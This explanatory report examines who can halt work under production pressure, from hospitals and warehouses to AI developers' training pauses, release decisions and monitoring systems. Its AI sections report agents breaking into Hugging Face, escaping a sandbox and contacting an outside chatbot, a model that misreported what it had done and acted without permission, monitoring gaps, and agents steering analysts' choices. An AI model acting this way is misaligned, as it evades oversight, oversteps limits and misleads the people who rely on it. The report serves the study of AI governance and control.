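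Soteria's results don't prove that discipline causes injuries. During the pandemic, Amazon also hired huge numbers of new workers, changed the layout of its warehouses and handled different orders, and any of these could have affected injury rates. Repeated lifting strains the back, which could plausibly explain Elderwand's finding, but people who pick quickly may also differ in other ways from those who pick slowly. If Amazon's leaders doubted the analysis, they could have tested the proposals at some randomly chosen warehouses and measured both injuries and late deliveries. It would have been reasonable to reject a permanent change because the evidence was weak, but the committee says they rejected it because of late deliveries, which would mean they put the production target first.

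Days after the report, Amazon settled a separate case with the federal workplace safety regulator. It agreed to pay $145,000 and adopt measures across the company to reduce strain injuries. The settlement left decisions about the pace of work largely with Amazon.

### Comparing the settings

| System | Who receives the prediction | Who decides | Who mainly pays for acting | Who mainly pays for not acting |
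|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | A rapid response nurse | The attending physician | Busy staff, and patients who receive needless treatment | The patient |
| Stanford's alert | The patient's nurse and physician | The same two people | Staff, who lose a few minutes | The patient |
| Samsung Medical Center's alert | The emergency team | A fixed rule sends the team, which chooses the treatment | The team, and others who need it | The patient |
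| Power shut-offs | The utility's forecasters and emergency staff | A senior utility official | Customers | People in the fire's path, and the utility |
| Amazon's studies | Researchers, then senior leaders | Senior leaders | Amazon, and customers whose orders arrive late | Warehouse workers |

The hospitals let predictions trigger an action most readily when the action was low-stakes. A score alone can prompt a meeting or bring a doctor to the bedside, but someone with medical training still chooses the treatment. In California, models help identify which power lines are at risk, but an official has to order a shutoff, which could leave hundreds of thousands of homes without power. At Amazon, the people most exposed to injury neither received the researchers' predictions nor took part in the decision.

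The people who decide also have different incentives. A physician loses time by responding and has a professional duty to the patient. A utility official works for a company that could go bankrupt after a fire, as PG&E did in 2019. Amazon's leaders are responsible for deliveries, while the worker bears much of the pain of a back injury, even when the company pays for treatment. The decisions in each setting roughly fit these incentives, but that doesn't show that the incentives caused them. PG&E may have cut the power because the danger was real, and Amazon's leaders may have sincerely doubted the research.

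California's power shut-offs have affected far fewer customers since 2021, when the commission made utilities bear more of the cost. Over the same years, the utilities also insulated or buried lines, learned to switch off smaller areas and had some milder autumns, so it's not possible to tell from the totals how much the new rule contributed.

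## Experiments, surveys and injury records on the use of authority

People may have the authority to stop a job and still not use it. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* describes a poll of 2,600 workers in 14 countries by the RAD Group, a consulting firm. Nearly all said their workplace had a policy that let anyone stop unsafe work, yet more than 60% said they wouldn't speak up or step in if they saw something unsafe. Some feared punishment or being shunned by colleagues. Others knew that if their department slowed down, another would have to speed up.

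The poll is weak evidence of what workers do, because they were predicting their own behaviour. A firm that advises employers on safety also gains if employers believe their policies aren't working. Researchers have since asked workers in more detail about stopping work, and one researcher rode along with repair crews to observe them.

### What workers say about stopping

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry for *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. They concluded that whether workers stop a job depends on the circumstances as well as their willingness, so a written authority to stop needs support from the rest of the workplace.

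The workers said it was hard to stop a job because they worried about how others would react, disagreed about how dangerous the job was, and doubted that anyone would find them credible. Experience and job security also made a difference. Support from managers and teammates helped, and so did a written policy, which workers could point to as their reason for stopping.

Focus groups can show why workers sometimes find it hard to stop work, but not how often they do. Workers are also likely to remember stops that led to an argument and forget the more common ones that nobody noticed.

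### Crews that stopped on most days

Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) studied those unnoticed stops in a follow-up paper, *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*. Havinga spent three months at a water company and went out with six crews, ten operators in all, who repaired leaks and burst mains. The researchers counted a stop whenever a crew did not finish a job, or considered not finishing it, at the time and with the people originally planned.

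A crew stopped at least one job on more than half of the days Havinga observed. The crew usually handed the job back to the dispatchers and explained what the next crew would need. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs.

The operators explained these decisions by saying that another crew had better tools or more people, that the job would outlast their shift, or that the repair would cut off customers' water around dinner time. They didn't think of these as safety decisions, but acting on some of these reasons also makes the work safer, since a crew with the right equipment takes fewer risks and a crew that goes home on time is less tired.

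Stopping was easy partly because nobody expected a crew to finish every job. Dispatchers accepted the crew's account of what a job needed, and operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not been punished. "Zero harm is a motto," one operator said, but people did stop when they felt unsafe.

Written procedures mattered less. Havinga saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement. An operator found that a job was inside a rail corridor and needed a rail observer, and he stopped the job without opening the checklist. All but one of the crews said that some checklist items were impossible to meet. Handing the job to another crew would not have helped, because that crew would have faced the same problem.

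Havinga and colleagues therefore doubt that giving people permission to stop, or training them to be assertive, is the best way to get them to stop. They add that stop-work policies often come with a pledge for workers to sign, which creates a duty to stop and lets the company blame a worker who didn't. They suggest giving crews other ways to complete a job, teaching new staff when to hand work over and involving operators in planning.

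Havinga and colleagues didn't test any of these suggestions, had no second company for comparison, and didn't measure whether the stops prevented injuries. The crews already had much of what a stop-work policy is meant to provide, because people listened to them and didn't punish them. So the study doesn't show that a policy is useless at a plant where managers punish stops, and Weber's focus groups suggest that it would help there. In an interview for the podcast The Safety of Work, the researcher said he had gone back through his field notes for this analysis after finishing the original project.

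The high rate of stopping doesn't necessarily contradict the RAD Group's poll. The group asked about confronting something unsafe, which might mean challenging a colleague or a boss. Someone could hand over jobs every day and still keep quiet when a supervisor takes a dangerous shortcut.

### What a spare compressor would change

The compressor example shows why having an alternative could matter more than having permission. If the plant buys a standby compressor, stopping the first one costs $50,000 for the changeover instead of $400,000 in lost output, and the company's break-even probability falls from 2% to 0.25%.

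The change matters more for the manager who bears 10% of the cost of a stop and 1% of the cost of a failure. A stop used to cost him $40,000, so he carried on whenever the risk of failure was below 20%. A stop now costs him $5,000, which lowers his threshold to 2.5%. He will stop on a warning of a 5% risk, although his authority and bonus scheme have not changed.

The alternative has to be safe and available, though. The night crew on Piper Alpha had a spare pump, and investigators believe that starting it caused the first explosion. Havinga and colleagues found that crews kept working on urgent jobs when no other crew could take over, and felt more pressure to continue when customers had no water. Most of the easy stops delayed a repair without much harm. A plant with one compressor and a customer waiting is closer to the urgent jobs, for which the study has much less evidence.

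### When staff override a model

The water crews were overriding a production target. Researchers have better data on staff who override a model's recommendation, because the software records both the recommendation and what the staff did.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a retailer of car replacement parts, where merchants could override software that recommended what to stock. On average, their overrides reduced profit by just under 6%, with the losses coming from established and declining products. Overrides raised profit for products whose sales were still growing, where the software had little history to learn from.

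Other studies in ordinary businesses also found that overrides often do harm. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 companies that used a test to rate job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with employees who left sooner. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies with actual sales. Managers had adjusted many of the forecasts by hand. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Raising a forecast helped less often than lowering it, which the researchers attributed to optimism.

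That last result is a reason to be careful about letting a production manager cancel warnings. If managers readily believe that sales will be good, they may just as readily believe that a compressor will last until the end of the shift. The results for new products support a different kind of override. An operator who hears a knock has information that the model lacks, as a merchant may have about a part that has just come on sale.

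None of these studies measured safety. A shop loses some sales when a merchant stocks the wrong brake pads, and this happens often enough that a year's average profit shows whether overriding is profitable. But a plant that ignores every warning of a 5% chance of a rare failure may well get through a year without a failure. A one-year profit study could therefore make ignoring the warnings look better, and it would miss any injury that the company didn't pay for.

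Medical experiments come closer to measuring harm. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes one in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists. Showing the radiologists its predictions still didn't improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode the tool when it was confident.

### Analysts who followed their AI agent

Merchants and radiologists overrode software too often, but people can also defer to it too readily. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, warn that a person's formal authorisation may not mean that a person made the decision. They cite a trial in which people, 86% of the time, chose the option that their AI agent secretly favoured.

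The trial comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, the company that makes the agent they tested. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which can write and run the code itself. According to a fuller account in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the analysts had to judge whether an advice programme for farms worked and recommend whether to expand it. They made four choices about method, each between two defensible options.

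For each choice, the researchers picked at random which option the agent would argue for. They told the agent not to distort the data and to change its position if the evidence went against it. The analysts knew nothing about this. If the agents had had no influence, analysts would have agreed with them about half the time. Obozrevatel, a Ukrainian news site, gives the agreement rate for each choice:

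| Choice | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% |
| How to weight the data | 90% |
| How to compare results | 82% |
| Which farms to include | 81% |

Overall agreement was 86%, so the random assignments determined most of the choices. If no analyst chose an option just to oppose the agent, reversing every assignment would have reversed about 72% of the analysts' decisions (86% minus 14%).

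Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. An engineer at the compressor who records her own assessment before seeing the model's score may therefore still abandon that assessment, but the record would show that she had changed her mind.

The analysts mostly didn't notice or didn't mention the influence. Mediafax says 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% credited them to the AI. About half (52%) of those who completed the final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the rest.

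TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* fairly objects that following a sound argument for a defensible option doesn't mean giving up one's judgement. The researchers had also strengthened the agents' preferences, so ordinary use may have a smaller effect, and they tested only one task and one model. The agents may also have helped. Three of the 50 analysts who used them made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without AI. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the agents helped.

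Still, the trial suggests that a signature doesn't prove a person made the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the analysts had formal authority over each choice and the agent had much of the real authority. The trial can't show whether people would follow an agent towards a dangerous option, but other experiments are more worrying on that point. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people who talked to manipulative agents came to rate the best option lower and harmful ones higher, yet they found these agents about as sound and informative as neutral ones. TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments with 3,132 people, in which the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. People became much less willing to say that they didn't know the answer. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled.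 Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped.

### A fixed threshold helped, up to a point

The agents had less influence on the analysts' final recommendation. When an agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. TecnoAndroid reports that the agents' effect on the overall recommendation, which includes the option of prolonging the programme, is statistically borderline. The one-sided *p*-values are 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between the analysts.

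The researchers' explanation is that by then the analysts had results to compare with a threshold set by the task, a 3% to 4% rise in productivity. This gives some support to pre-agreed triggers, since an agent has less room to persuade people who must compare a number with a limit. But earlier choices about method helped to produce that number. A rule to stop the compressor above 2% would have the same weakness. An AI agent that helps engineers decide what counts as a failure, which sensor readings to exclude or how to weight old repairs could move a 3% estimate below 2% before the supervisor sees it.

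### Testing whether approval is real

Pistillo and colleagues propose that organisations test the people who approve an AI system's proposals by inserting some deliberately flawed ones and counting how many the approvers reject. They point to precedents in the United States, where airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens and medical laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results inspectors already know.

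A plant could test supervisors in a simulator by giving them recommendations to keep running that contradict the readings on the screen. The test would need many of these, because a supervisor who rejected all 20 flawed recommendations could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 14% of flawed ones over the long run. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate how well people perform, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

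The proposal also doesn't account for production targets. A supervisor in a simulator loses nothing by rejecting bad advice. She may spot every flaw there and still keep the real compressor running, because stopping it would mean losing the day's output. Researchers have mostly used injury records to study how targets affect safety.

### Injuries when a company barely meets its forecast

Stock market analysts publish forecasts of companies' profits, and a company's share price often falls when it misses a forecast. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) matched these forecasts to US government records of injuries at individual workplaces. They reasoned that a company that barely meets its forecast has probably strained to do so.

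Injury and illness rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher in companies that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts than in those that missed them or beat them comfortably. For a company with 1,000 workers and 40 injuries in a normal year, that would mean two to six more injuries. Caskey and Ozel linked the difference to heavier workloads and to cuts in spending that managers can easily postpone, which includes safety training and maintenance.

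Busy years probably don't explain the extra injuries at companies that just met their forecasts. If high demand had raised both profits and injuries, without any manager trading safety for profit, companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had even more injuries, but they had fewer. Companies that often just meet their forecasts may also differ in other ways, such as having managers who push hard on everything, and this is harder to rule out. Employers report these injuries themselves, so if managers under pressure hid some of them, the true difference would be larger.

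In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates rose when companies had more debt or lost cash flow, and fell when they received extra cash. This makes it more plausible that financial pressure causes injuries, though that pressure need not come from a forecast.

Neither pair of researchers could observe whether anyone refused to stop a machine. Even at a plant where every supervisor has the authority to stop, a tired worker may get hurt during a rushed quarter when no warning has appeared. The results still suggest that a plant should watch the use of stop authority most closely in the last weeks before a financial deadline.

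### Union mines and the power to withdraw miners

Caskey and Ozel found that the link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were stronger and where a company's insurance premiums depended more on its workers' claims. The second result fits the idea that managers take more care when the company pays for the harm.

Coal mining offers more direct evidence about unions. The national contract of the United Mine Workers of America, the main US coal miners' union, provides for a safety committee of miners at each mine. If the committee finds an area imminently dangerous, the employer has to withdraw the miners. This lets people who don't answer to the production manager override production, though members who close an area arbitrarily can lose their seats.

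Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union underground mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. After allowing for differences such as mine size, she found that union mines had roughly 15% to 30% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and roughly 30% to 80% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare. The advantage was clearest at larger mines.

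Union mines also reported more injuries in total. Morantz thinks this is because miners and managers there report minor injuries more fully, so she relies on deaths and serious injuries that are hard to hide. A plant that gives its staff more authority should likewise expect to record more stops and near misses in the first year, even if the work is getting safer.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the power to withdraw miners. Unions also train their members, accompany government inspectors and protect miners who complain, and any of these could explain the result. Union mines may also have differences in geology, age or management that the data don't capture. Earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s found no such benefit, although miners in union mines already had safety committees then. Either the older data were too poor to show the benefit, or the committees need something else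 to be effective, such as a company that expects the inspector to back them.

### An experiment on authority itself

None of these studies tested an AI warning that conflicted with a real production target, and it is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had no output to lose. The merchants had real money at stake but no danger to avoid. The hospital trials of warning systems come closest, but they varied the warning rather than anyone's authority. The online surveys and mock juries only asked people to judge what someone else had done.

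A company with many similar machines could run the missing experiment. It would give every supervisor the same warnings and choose at random which of them could stop a machine above 2% without asking. The others would still need the plant manager's approval. Automatic trips would stay in place for everyone, and engineers would open each stopped machine to look for the fault.

Counting failures would take too long. Suppose that supervisors who need approval stop the machine after 40% of warnings, those who don't need approval stop it after 60%, and 5% of ignored warnings lead to a failure. Failures would then follow 3% of all warnings in the first group and 2% in the second. The company would need about 3,800 warnings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. It would need only about 100 in each group to detect the difference in stops, or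 somewhat more because decisions by the same supervisor tend to be similar.

The number of stops doesn't measure safety either, since supervisors could stop more machines but choose them less well. The faults engineers found and the output lost would help show whether the stops were worthwhile. If supervisors with the new authority stopped 20 more machines per 100 warnings and engineers found no more faults than before, the company would have paid $8 million for very little benefit.

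## AI developers: who may stop a training run or a release

For companies that build the most advanced AI models, the production targets are training schedules and release dates, and the predictions come from safety evaluations. In these evaluations, staff test whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, for instance, or whether it lies about what it has done. A worrying result changes nothing until someone halts the training run or delays the release, and a delay gives competitors time to catch up.

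A safety evaluation is also harder to act on than a predicted 5% risk that a compressor will fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sorts models into tiers of capability and sets no probability at which a release must stop. It covers risks such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI treats a one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Unlike a compressor, some models can also recognise a test and behave differently. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to tell ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

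### What the companies' own rules say

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare risk reports | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | Senior executives, including the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| Can a board body reverse the decision? | Yes, on paper | The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no stated veto | The framework names none |

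Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protection. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the framework's High capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development, so OpenAI may have to stop a training run as well as a release.

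The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* (2024) that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. An appendix to the framework also lets the board reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced a stronger power for the committee, which can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

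The executives responsible for a release therefore can't cancel the committee's authority to stop it. But the committee relies on those executives for much of its information, so they may still have much of the real authority. No public account shows the committee blocking a release the leadership wanted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life. The review's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which suggests the group doesn't see every case.

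In August 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This AI-written summary of press reports presents the change as a loss of oversight. The change would be most worrying if the assessors now report to managers with a release date to meet, but the summary doesn't establish that they do.

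Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving training and release decisions. Staff could report breaches to this officer anonymously. Pistillo and colleagues say that senior people at the leading companies still make training and release decisions.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's board. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic. These review powers help it learn about a danger, but it could block a release only through the directors it elects.

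The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Bodies inside Google decide whether the case is good enough. No committee of the parent company's board has a stated role, so an outsider can't tell who would overrule an executive determined to keep to a release date.

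### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy implicitly required the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind, according to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped that requirement in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

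Anthropic gave two main reasons for revising its AI safety policy. According to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, the company had found it increasingly hard to determine when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors raced ahead.

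The calculation for the compressor gives some support to Kaplan's argument. If one company's pause removed only a tenth of the risk, because competitors would build an equally dangerous model anyway, the danger would have to be ten times as likely to justify the pause as it would if the pause removed all the risk.

Critics answer that every company can say this about the others, in which case nobody stops. The new condition also depends on how large a lead Anthropic believes it has, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to think the lead is small. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that without fixed triggers, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

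The critics are right that the promise now binds Anthropic much less. Whether that makes the world less safe depends on whether competitors would respond to a pause, and there is little evidence on that. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report, describes OpenAI's 30 November 2026 proposal to require every leading developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, so that cautious companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. Such a rule would remove much of Anthropic's reason for the lead condition, but companies would have to agree to it and someone would have to enforce it.

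### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

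On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. Failing to rule out the danger was enough to require action, whereas NASA's managers made engineers show that the shuttle Columbia was unsafe.

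On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider, two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. The wider pause seems to have been voluntary, because OpenAI described its new approach as extending beyond the existing framework.

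The announcement uses "we" throughout and doesn't name who ordered the pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, connected the pause to a model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group normally advises and the leadership decides, but no public record confirms that this happened here.

The same announcement is much clearer about who can stop a single piece of work. If the monitoring software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is close to a pre-agreed trigger, and it makes stopping the default. Even when nothing goes wrong, the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

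On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timeline, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until two and a half hours after that. If the alarm was of the most urgent kind, the August rule called for a pause about two hours sooner. The timeline doesn't show whether staff were still deciding, needed someone's permission or had trouble shutting the run down.

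OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives 1 October as the restart date. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The report doesn't name who judged the fixes sufficient, so it is as unclear who had the authority to restart training as who had the authority to stop it.

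During the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In November the company announced Control Room, a system that can block further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job involving agents must be linked to an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests, much as an automatic trip leaves a plant in its safe state.

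Control Room also gives monitoring software limited authority to end a job without waiting for a person. Control Room should help if the delay in September came from shutting the run down or from waiting for a person. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding, and the decision stays with them, a 35-second shutdown would save little time.

An automatic stop also depends on monitoring that detects the problem. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

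### The release that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra was due for public release in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

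OpenAI's November statement on managing risk also mentions holding the model back, so press reports aren't the only evidence for the decision, but the detailed reasons come largely from Jain's interview. In the passages that thezvi quotes, the decision is attributed to "the company", not to any individual or committee. Researchers evidently raised the alarm, but it is unclear whether they recommended cancelling the release, whether the Safety Advisory Group met, or whether the board's committee would have stepped in if executives had wanted to go ahead.

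The case is also a mild test of whether safety can override a production target. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the "normal course" because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that misleads its users is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so commercial and safety staff may have agreed. Like the plant with a spare compressor, OpenAI could also stop with less loss, because it could fall back on GPT-6 Astra, then less than a month old. The company gave up a release date and some training work, but it kept much of what it had built and hoped to train later models from the same base. A harder test would be a model that pleased its users, made a lot of money and failed a safety evaluation.

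### Decisions that only people may make

These accounts assume that people make the final decision. Pistillo and colleagues find that people at the leading companies still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential choices. They expect this to change because AI agents already do much of the research and check one another's work. They call this process "handoff", which will be complete when agents develop their own successors without human direction or approval.

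The pressure to hand decisions over to AI comes from wanting work done faster. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, the same work would take about a fifth of the time. People spend some of that time doing other things, but they also use some of it to check the work.

People already see very little of what the agents do. At Anthropic, monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and staff review about 50 of them. Other software filters and summarises the flags, so it largely determines which warnings reach anyone able to stop a run. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, staff would take nearly two years to clear them at that rate, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

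Pistillo and colleagues want each company to publish a list of decisions it will never delegate to AI. Candidates include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the monitoring of agents, and shutting down agents or training runs. Control Room, however, lets software end a job, which is useful in an emergency. Reserving every shutdown for people would slow the response, so it would make more sense to let software stop a run and require a person to restart it.

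No company has yet clearly said which decisions it will always reserve for people. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions" but did not specify which. They also ask companies to report every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people.

A list alone wouldn't ensure that people exercise their own judgement, as the analysts who followed their AI agent 86% of the time showed. The planted-flaw tests that Pistillo and colleagues propose would help, but they suit frequent decisions, such as code changes, better than rare ones. A chief executive may approve only a few major releases a year and would probably notice a fake one. The tests should also include sound proposals, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would score perfectly.

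### When a government wants to stop a model

Governments have few direct powers to stop a model for safety reasons. Export control, one of the blunter ones, governs who may receive a technology, so an official can use it to interrupt a model's availability without finding that the model failed a safety evaluation. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to suspend models. The EU AI Act's oversight duties mostly concern how people use a system, but another article lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

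President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't create a power to halt anything.

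The accord has had some effect, though. In November, OpenAI cited it as one reason for agreeing to give four outside organisations access to its models, source code, training data and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the four as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. As ITPro describes the agreements, the assessors can investigate and report, but the decision to stop a training run or a release remains with OpenAI.

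According to Pistillo and colleagues, two bills introduced in Congress in July would grant emergency powers over AI: the FRONTIER Act to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

In November, a panel of four experts appointed by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that state officials be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so the company would still decide first. The recommendation isn't binding, and the legislature would have to pass a law. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

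The panel's report deals only with catastrophic risk. State law currently defines this by the size of the harm, as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or damage. An official would still have to judge how likely such an event was. Suppose a shutdown costs $200 million and would prevent the event. If the event would cost $1 billion, the shutdown is worthwhile when the probability is above 20%. If it would cost $50 billion, the shutdown is worthwhile above 0.4%. A law could leave that judgement to officials or set a lower standard of proof for larger harms.

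One objection is that officials might stop models too readily because, like California's electricity companies, they would bear little of the harm from a needless shutdown. A shutdown could also cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model. A company should therefore be able to challenge an order in court quickly. California's courts can generally review the orders of state agencies, but a short shutdown may be over before they rule. As with other reversible stops, it would be reasonable to let the order take effect first and hold the hearing within days.

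The state can also learn of an incident too late to stop it. The panel wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. OpenAI ended its runaway training run in September within three hours, so a state official notified at the new deadline would have learned of it about two days after it ended. The power to order a shutdown would be more useful against a company that kept a dangerous model in service for weeks. The panel also wants large developers to show that they can shut down their models, which would help whoever orders a shutdown.

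### Stops that nobody announces

Most of what is known about these decisions comes from the companies. They choose which pauses to announce and how to explain them, and a public pause can also show customers and regulators that a company takes safety seriously. OpenAI evidently lost time through its August and September stops, since it halted important work. The value of stopping is harder to judge without knowing what the models would have done otherwise.

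The announced pauses are also a biased sample, in the opposite direction from accident reports, because companies announce the warnings they acted on. If a researcher asked to stop a training run, a manager refused and nothing went wrong, neither kind of record would include the request. Two stops in two months could therefore come from a company that acts on nearly every serious warning or from one that overrules most of them.

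Outside assessors could help, but they depend on the companies for access. Pistillo and colleagues say that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, METR's study of Anthropic, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway through the study. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The state panel suggested that officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. It also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about refused requests.

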